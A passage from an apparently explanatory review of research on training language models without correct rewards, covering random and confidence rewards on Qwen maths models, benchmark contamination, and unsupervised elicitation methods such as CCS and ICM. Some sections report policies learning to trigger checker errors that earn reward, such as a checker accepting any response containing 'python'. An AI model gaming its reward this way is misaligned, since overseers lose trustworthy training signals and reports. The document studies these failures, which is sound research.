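Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 responses contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and had to predict its output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the observed gain.

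The researchers also tested the habit directly by making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. However, code can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained as much on MATH-500 as before.

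The evidence that clipping explains the improvement is mixed. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, but results varied widely between runs and some did improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs. The paper also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less persuasive than the runs, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages out over many updates, while even a small consistent bias from clipping accumulates.

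The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* keeps the clipping explanation. It also states that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

### Remembered answers

Another explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the benchmark's questions and answers were in the text the model was first trained on. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. The first two columns of figures show how often the model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word, and the last two show how often it answered correctly despite seeing only part of the question.

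| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rest of problem | Llama-3.1-8B, rest of problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answer | Llama-3.1-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen much of MATH-500, but not LiveMathBench, which was released later. Wu and colleagues then trained it on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorised. True answers produced steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only incorrect responses quickly damaged the model. This supports contamination as an explanation, but the new test also changed the type of problem, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be of little use for long calculations.

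Part of the gain on MATH-500 came from an unfairly low starting score. The Qwen base models were much less accurate with the official chat template, a fixed layout for prompts, than without it. Wu and colleagues found that training largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the accuracy it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu say that reported gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training.

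Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the network for signs of memorized answers. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the questions, rose. For Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The researchers also copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original then gave the trained model's correct answers. It often did when the copied layer was 20 or earlier, but much less often from layer 21 onwards. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it.

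These measurements help locate the change, but they are weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. They used MinervaMath as one of their two main contaminated benchmarks, but in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute that rise to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

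### The state of the starting model

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. If rewards are based on the true answers, the correct responses' rewards exceed the group average by a total of n(G − n)/G. They call the amount of this total lost under random rewards the *damage*, and show that its expected value is also n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, the expected damage falls from 4 when half the responses are correct to 1.75 when 14 are.

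This can explain why training disturbs a strong model less, but not why the model improves. On average, the damage cancels the entire signal that true answers would have given. The formula also gives the same value for 2 correct responses as for 14.

Chen and colleagues still found that random rewards can improve a model outside the Qwen family. A Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs improved its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, before that run became unstable. Its gains were similar with clipping on. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence against contamination as the explanation, although they also state that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

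Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the quality of the responses from the state of the model that learns from them. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training on text and one from early in a further stage on more selective material. They had each checkpoint write a set of responses to synthetic arithmetic word problems, then trained each checkpoint on each set with identical random rewards, using 16 runs per combination.

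| Who wrote the responses | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so the number of correct responses that happened to be rewarded can't explain the difference. Leaked answers can't fully explain it either, because the problems were synthetic. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoint had abilities it was not yet using reliably, and that almost any training on the task could bring them out.

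In a further test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. One model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The reward and the questions were both meaningless in the successful runs, so the useful information must have come from the instruction and the model.

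The best results make this look more dependable than it is. In the second row of the table, one run reached 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Across 12 checkpoints from the later stage, each trained on its own responses, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Picking the best run by its test score also uses ground truth.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compares random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards on 10,000 varied ones. It reports that narrow training can improve performance in the subject trained on if the model already tends to answer correctly, while broad training makes the model's output more random and damages its abilities. The two sets differed in size as well as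 breadth, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth.

### Wrong rewards, right answers elsewhere

Confidence and voting rewards can also improve a model while favouring wrong answers. In the follow-up to their single-problem runs, He and colleagues trained six copies of the model, each on a different problem. The responses they rewarded most were mostly wrong, yet after training every copy correctly answered two test problems that the model had originally got wrong.

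The two test problems were not a random sample, since both were among the few that had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model's confidence therefore already favoured the correct answers. Training on an unrelated problem apparently sharpened the model in general, and this was enough for it to answer them correctly.

A larger experiment had a similar result. He et al. selected 32 competition problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training with the majority-vote reward, one or two pseudo-labels were correct at a few early steps, and none were correct after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that the votes were mostly right.

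### Controls that would separate the explanations

A benchmark gain alone does not show that a reward encodes correctness. The most direct control is to repeat the run with random rewards, keeping the same model, prompts and number of updates. The difference between the two gains is the informative result, and it should be averaged over several runs because results with random rewards vary so much. The random baseline also accounts for improvements in formatting and any general effect of practising the task.

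Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families. They found that TTRL's voting reward consistently improved Qwen models but often did not improve others. The improvement that Zuo and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is therefore better evidence that the voting reward was informative than their larger gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Test questions should be newer than the model or freshly generated, and the starting score should be measured with the prompt format that works best for the model before training.

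Researchers can also check the reward itself during training, if they have true answers for some of the questions. The share of rewards that match an answer key can mislead, as it did for TTRL. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, use a better measure:

J = 1 − (share of wrong responses rewarded) − (share of correct responses not rewarded)

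An answer key has J = 1. A coin toss has J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and so does a reward that is always 0. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 10 are correct, 15 share a wrong answer that wins the vote, and 75 give other wrong answers. The reward is correctly 0 for those 75, so it matches the answer key 75% of the time. But it is 1 for 15 of the 90 wrong responses and for none of the correct ones, so J = 1 − 0.17 − 1 = −0.17, which is worse than a coin toss.

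The policy can learn to trigger errors that earn it reward, so measuring the error rate only at the start of training is not enough. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can trigger may cause collapse even if they are rare at first. In an arithmetic experiment they describe, the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no such error.

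## Can a reward model be trained from coherent labels alone?

Majority voting and confidence scoring evaluate a response using only the model's output for the same question. A search for coherent labels uses many questions at once, and the resulting labels can replace the human comparisons normally used to train a reward model.

### A statement and its opposite

The idea goes back to Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced. CCS answers yes-or-no questions from a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

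For each question, the program writes one statement that answers "Yes", x⁺, and one that answers "No", x⁻. It runs both through the language model and records the activations at the end of each. The most obvious difference between them is the final word. To remove it, the program subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements. A small *probe* then converts the adjusted activations φ̃ into a probability that the statement is true:

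p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only θ and b, and leaves the language model as it was. The loss for each question is

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when at least one probability is 0. Either term alone would allow a useless solution, as the first two rows of the table show.

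| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups without establishing which group is true. Burns and colleagues describe a way to identify the true group in principle, using compound statements, but in their tests they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers.

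Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Prompts containing wrong answers easily misled UnifiedQA, lowering its direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations evidently still carried information about the right answer even when the model's output was wrong.

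### Scoring a whole set of labels

The CCS loss compares each statement only with its own opposite, so any feature that differs between the two can satisfy it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) also requires labels on different questions to be consistent with each other. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works with written labels instead of activations.

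Let D be a list of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, each True or False. The program shows the model every labelled claim except one and computes the probability of the missing label. Repeating this for each claim and adding the logarithms gives the *mutual predictability* of the labels:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

A person also supplies a rule about which labels contradict each other, and I(D) counts the violations. The score of the whole set is

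U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose the list contains two questions with two proposed answers each: 7 × 8 = 56, 7 × 8 = 54, 6 × 9 = 54 and 6 × 9 = 52. The rule is that two different answers to one question cannot both be true. This table uses made-up probabilities to show how the score works.

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 1 |
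|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −4.42 |

Labelling everything True has the highest mutual predictability, because a model given three True labels can predict the fourth by copying the pattern, without doing any arithmetic. The penalty moves this labelling to last place because it breaks the rule once for each question, and the formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, for a total of four violations. The second row, which reverses the correct labels, scores worse than the first because the model has learned from text what "True" means. ICM can therefore use the meaning of the labels to tell the two groups apart, which CCS cannot do.

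The rules still allow all four claims to be labelled False, since two proposed answers can both be wrong. For comparisons of two responses the rule is stricter, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must get opposite labels. This excludes labelling every claim True or every claim False.

The penalty is also weak in practice. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, at which the all-True labels in the example would score higher (−25.1) than the correct labels (−44.6). They found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

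### How the search works

Trying every combination of labels is impossible for a list of realistic length, so ICM builds up the set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to eight claims and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that a rule connects to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. It gives this claim the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the others.
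4. It looks for contradictions. For a contradictory pair, it tries every permitted combination of labels and chooses the one with the highest U.
5. It computes the change in the score, Δ. If the score rose, it keeps the new labels. If not, it keeps them with probability exp(Δ/T).

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat while T, the temperature, slowly falls from 10. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the start and a 21% chance after 1,000 rounds. This technique, called simulated annealing, lets the search move away from a mediocre set of labels early on and makes it more selective later.

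Repairing contradictions before scoring also helps the search recover from wrong labels. A new correct label may contradict several wrong ones, and the algorithm can change those before deciding whether to keep the new label. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong. However, starting with random labels on every claim worked badly because the search often got stuck.

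### Results with known answers

The January 2026 version of the paper tests ICM on four tasks with Llama 3.1 models that had no training beyond predicting text. The models had to judge whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true, which of two responses to a request from the Alpaca dataset was more helpful and harmless, and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each set of labels or given them as examples in the prompt, except in the CCS column, which gives the accuracy of the CCS probe.

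| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM | Benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

ICM nearly matched the benchmarks' own labels on three tasks and beat human labels on Alpaca. The Alpaca training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test used the majority view of four, so ICM predicted what a group would prefer better than one person's choices did.

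Wen and colleagues included the gender task because people are bad at it but the correct answers are known. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, compared with about 80% for ICM. This is a rare case where researchers could check label-free training on a task the model does better than people. It is also a narrow case, because every question has a definite answer in the writer's self-reported gender.

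A further test compared ICM's labels with correct labels that the researchers had randomly corrupted until both sets were equally accurate. Models did better with ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels, even the wrong ones, agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. That helps training, but it also makes the mistakes systematic, so a reward model could learn them.

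### How much does the search contribute?

A follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, suggests that much simpler methods achieve most of ICM's gain. Fabien Roger worked on both papers. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. The examples apparently show the model what the task is, even when their labels are random.

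Combining two other ingredients, *bootstrapping* and the consistency rules, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The researchers had the model label some claims, enforced the rules, reused the resulting labels as examples for labelling more claims (the bootstrapping step), and repeated the process. Fine-tuning with this method closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. The method never computes mutual predictability but probably increases it indirectly, because the model chooses each label in view of earlier ones.

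The same researchers could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without correct answers to compare against, nobody would know to stop at the peak. The search is also slow. The model must re-evaluate all the existing labels each time it adds a new one, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the work.

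More seriously, they found that the code for the TruthfulQA experiment used the correct labels to determine which answers had to share a label. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule required all four to be True or all four False, because the benchmark gives them the same label. A model that could rule out just one of them would get the others right too. The 90.9% result on TruthfulQA is therefore not fully label-free.

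The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which may have made the untrained models look worse than they were. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without examples, compared with about 65% in the ICM paper, and the prompt may explain part of the difference. This also weakens one of Wen and colleagues' arguments against contamination, that the untrained models performed close to chance on the benchmarks.

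All of these results come from training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods improved less, stayed the same or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that small training sets mostly bring out what a model already knows, while large ones teach it something new.

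### From coherent labels to an assistant

Wen and colleagues then used coherent labels to train a reward model for a chat assistant based on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 4 Sonnet. They built 5,000 comparisons around the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" and had the pretrained model label them.

The responses were too long for thousands to fit in one prompt, so the researchers adapted the search. They divided the comparisons into groups, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all the groups but one, used that copy to relabel the group left out, and repeated this for every group. Where two labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was more confident about. A model can predict the remaining labels from the other groups' labels, so the procedure approximates mutual predictability.

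Two reward models were made by fine-tuning Claude 4 Sonnet, one on the final labels and the other on high-quality human labels. Each was then used to train an assistant through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Its scores on chat prompts also rose about 2.5 times as fast during training as the other assistant's.

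A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded the assistants, so the comparison relies on another proxy for human judgment. If the production model and the coherent labels share a bias, such as one toward a particular style, the grades would not reveal it.

A more direct test used RewardBench, a benchmark that checks how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The unsupervised Claude 4 Sonnet reward model was right 79% of the time on average, less often than the model trained on 5,000 human labels. The gap was large on difficult chat comparisons and on a mathematics set, where the human-labelled model reached 66% and most of the others were near chance. However, in an earlier experiment with smaller Haiku models, which Anthropic reported in 2025, the unsupervised reward model beat its human-supervised counterpart. Wen and colleagues explain that a model's existing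 abilities limit the quality of its own labels, while good human labels can add information.

People still chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest", selected the prompts, and wrote the rule that opposite claims need opposite labels. On Alpaca, which uses a rule of the same form, the search nearly always gave every example the same label when the rule was removed. Wen and colleagues expect that people would also have to check whether the model interprets such principles as intended.

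### Coherence as a short description

Why should labels that fit together tend to be correct? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give an answer based on compression. They define the coherence χ of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

χ is the logarithm of the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set. An efficient code needs about −log₂ P bits for a message with probability P, so −χ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the set. Answers that follow from a common principle have a shorter description than a list of unrelated exceptions.

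Their example is choosing one sauce for a burger and one for fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%. Four other combinations, with mustard or another sauce on the burger and ketchup or another sauce on the fries, have 17.5% each. For either food alone, mayonnaise is not the most popular choice, because it has a probability of 30% and two other sauces have 35% each. But mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits to describe and each of the other four combinations takes 2.51, so it is the most coherent pair.

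ICM's measure is slightly different because it predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones. In the sauce example, either mayonnaise answer makes the other certain, so the pair has a perfect mutual predictability of 0. If only one person in a thousand chose mayonnaise, but those people always chose it for both, the pair's mutual predictability would still be 0, while its coherence would fall to about −10 bits. Mutual predictability can therefore favour an improbable set of labels that support one another, which also helps explain why the search can drift towards uniform labels.

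Qiu and colleagues connect short descriptions to accuracy with a standard kind of bound from learning theory. Suppose we have correct labels for N randomly chosen questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible set of answers satisfies

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the N questions| ≤ √((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the two accuracies can differ by at most 23 points for a set of answers that takes 50 bits to describe. At 500 bits, the limit is 71 points. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the labelled questions by luck.

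The paper's main theorem concerns a learner that maximises accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty for description length. The theorem gives a lower bound on the learner's accuracy, which is highest when the probabilities used to measure length are as close as possible to those of the process that produced the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that process.

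The theorem does not prove that coherence finds the truth. It applies only when δ is extremely small, so it concerns the most unlucky cases. Qiu and colleagues point out that a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than another method on ordinary problems, and they did not compare coherence with other penalties in experiments. Above all, the theorem assumes some correct labels for the task. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that a search without such labels can achieve the same result, on the grounds that the pretrained model already encodes its training data.

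### Debate and bootstrapping

The same framework covers other methods that use a model to improve its own answers. This framework uses *Gibbs sampling*, a standard procedure that repeatedly picks one answer and resamples it given all the others. In the long run, the procedure visits each set of answers in proportion to the set's joint probability raised to a power k. When k is large, it mostly visits the most coherent sets.

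In a debate, one copy of a model argues for a proposition and another argues against it, and each revises its argument in response to the other's. Qiu and colleagues identify this as Gibbs sampling with only two answers. The match is exact if the debaters take turns. In the paper's pseudocode, both debaters reply at once to the previous round, so the two arguments in a round do not respond to each other and the guarantee fails for that pair. In either case, the theory covers how well the arguments fit together, not whether a judge who reads them will reach the right verdict.

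Bootstrapping fits approximately. If a model answers questions one after another with all its earlier answers in the prompt, the definition of χ implies that it produces each set of answers with exactly its joint probability, which is the case k = 1. The paper proves that the error stays small when k is close to 1, but it offers no useful guarantee for large k, which concentrates probability on the most coherent answers.

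Too much optimisation can also make the answers worse. Qiu and colleagues ran 40 rounds of sampling on sets of 100 GSM8K questions with a small Llama model. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, and identifying that round requires an answer key. In another experiment, which they describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised its answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions. Although nobody had asked for a uniform tone, the scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis began to read like a spiritual reflection.

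### Coherence as a projection

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, instead call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to any two inputs that are equivalent for the task, such as a question and its paraphrase. They improve a model by replacing it with the closest coherent model, an operation called *projection*. They measure closeness with Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared distance and KL divergence.

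Let π₀ be the original model, π̂ its projection and π* an ideal model. If π* is itself coherent, the divergence B satisfies

B(π*, π̂) ≤ B(π*, π₀) − B(π̂, π₀)

The projection brings the model closer to the ideal, π*, by at least the distance it moves the model. This is a version of Pythagoras's theorem, and it holds even when π* is unknown.

A model can move closer to the correct answers and still be right less often. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a question and 0.2 for a paraphrase. Under squared distance, the closest coherent model gives 0.55 to both. If the correct answer is "no", the total squared error falls from 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85 to 2 · 0.55² = 0.605, as the theorem guarantees. But the coherent model favours the wrong answer for both wordings, while the original did so for only one.

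Projection stays closer to the original model than a search for the most coherent answers does. A model that answers "1" to every question is also perfectly coherent under this definition, but it is normally far from the original model, so projection would not choose it. However, projection uses only the links between equivalent inputs, so it cannot use one arithmetic claim to help label another, as ICM can. People also have to specify which inputs are equivalent, and a paraphrase that subtly changes a question would force the model to give the same answer to two different questions.

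### What the pretrained model must already know

Whichever definition of coherence we use, the correct answers have to come from the pretrained model. Projection only reconciles the model's existing answers. A search for short descriptions succeeds only if the model makes the correct labels easy to describe. Qiu and colleagues require the correct set of answers to be more probable than the sets the model would typically produce, although the correct set need not contain the most likely answer to every question.

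Correct labels can be more coherent than a typical set of labels without being the most coherent. Suppose the correct labels take 50 bits to describe, a typical set takes 60, and a common misconception applied consistently takes 40. A perfect search for the shortest description would return the misconception. Qiu and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that pretraining makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, but they acknowledge that it may not be enough to single out the right answers, which remains an open question.

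The benefit of ICM varies with what a model knows. On TruthfulQA, it matched correct labels with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but fell moderately short with the 8-billion-parameter one. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei found similar differences between subjects. They applied ICM to moral judgements with four open models, and its labels agreed with human ones at least 81% of the time on Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements. With the smaller Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on comparisons of which situation is more pleasant. The larger model's accuracy on those comparisons rose from 76% to 82%.

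Another of their results is harder to interpret. They asked models whether people with 213 different identities have, or should have, various human rights, and counted a failure whenever a model did not affirm the right. ICM cut failures from about 12% for the pretrained models to 4.1%. But labelling every statement True would have produced no failures, so the improvement could come from the preference for uniform labels rather than better moral judgement.

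ICM also fails when the desired label reflects a preference the model cannot infer, such as a liking for poems that mention the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of CCS and ICM make success look easier than it would be in practice, because those tests often have balanced labels, questions with definite answers, and no feature more prominent to the model than truth.

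## What does a coherence search find when truth is not the most prominent feature?

A search for coherent labels can find a feature other than truth, because a statement and its opposite differ in other ways too. One may match the opinion of a character in the prompt while the other contradicts it, or one may appeal to the political left and the other to the right. Labels based on such a feature can be just as consistent as labels based on truth, but the method relies on the true labels being the most consistent.

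### Any yes-or-no feature can be consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this for Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Take any feature h that is either 0 or 1 for each question q. Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of h(q) and the "No" statement 1 − h(q). The two terms of the loss are then

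consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0

confidence = min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0

The loss is as low as it can be, whatever h is. In the example below, each column is a different probe, and each number is the probability that probe gives to "Yes". Alice believes that every odd number is prime.

| Question | Truth | Truth reversed | Alice's belief | Two-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 7 prime? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
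| Is 9 prime? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 11 prime? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is 15 prime? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CCS loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Imperfect probes have the same problem. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. Subtracting both from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The sums, 1.1 and 0.9, are equally far from 1, so the consistency term doesn't change. The original confidence term slightly favours probabilities near 0 over those near 1, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected it to treat both alike. With this correction, reversing a probe's answers to any selection of questions leaves the loss the same. Any probe can therefore be turned into a probe for any other feature without changing the loss.

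These theorems are about the CCS loss and don't show which feature training will find. In practice, a CCS probe is linear, so it can use only features that the network represents linearly. Which of these features it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training algorithm, and Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect it to be truth.

### Which group is the true one?

Reversing every answer is a special case of the same result, so CCS cannot determine which of its two groups is the true one. That choice, the *sign* of the probe, requires other information, and researchers have usually used correct labels.

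Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find the sign without labels. A pair with one statement from each group contains one true statement and one false one, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that the "and" statement falls into is therefore the false group. This works because "and" and "or" treat true and false differently, whereas negation treats them symmetrically.

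The method needs a model that handles compound statements well, and it assumes that the two groups differ in truth. If the groups instead reflect what Alice believes, the same procedure could identify which statements she accepts, because a coherent set of beliefs also obeys the rules for "and" and "or".

The comparison rule in Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) has the same symmetry, since opposite labels stay opposite when every label is reversed. Only the pretrained model's understanding of words such as "better" determines which of the two labelings the search chooses. A reward model trained on the reversed labels would prefer the worse response, and a policy trained on that reward model would learn to produce it.

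### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice in Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Besides CCS, they used two standard methods that don't use logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

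The main task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, all the methods did well on Chinchilla's activations. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by their last word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. Probes trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

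Nobody would expect such words in real data, so another experiment added an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her verdict on the review, which was chosen at random. The unsupervised methods recovered Alice's verdict rather than the sentiment of the review. This is a harsh test for a model that predicts text, because the prompt makes it likely that the next speaker will copy her. The probes also may not have tracked a belief at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could instead have detected whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word in Alice's verdict.

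In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a short text. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave a wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, but it never stated her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answers for companies while still doing well on other topics. Simple word matching is a less likely explanation here. But PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the correct topic, so the effect depends on the method as well as the prompt.

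T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by distracting features. Alice had to repeat her opinion about the reviews several times before the unsupervised methods reliably found it, and her dislike of companies had little effect. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction training made the model more robust.

### Why prominence matters

*Salience* is how prominently a model represents a feature, and so how easily an unsupervised method finds it. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, show how salience affects CCS. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b activations from five datasets on which CCS normally works well, removing each term of the loss in turn. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, but only 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone.

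The term based on logic therefore contributed less than the confidence term, which only rewards confident answers. A probe gives confident answers when the activations are widely spread along its direction, so the confidence term pushes it towards directions with high variance. This also explains why CCS gave similar answers to PCA, which finds the directions of highest variance, in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Truth often lies in a high-variance direction because researchers build pairs of statements that differ in little else. When the pairs are less clean, the result depends on the probe's random starting point. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points across starting points.

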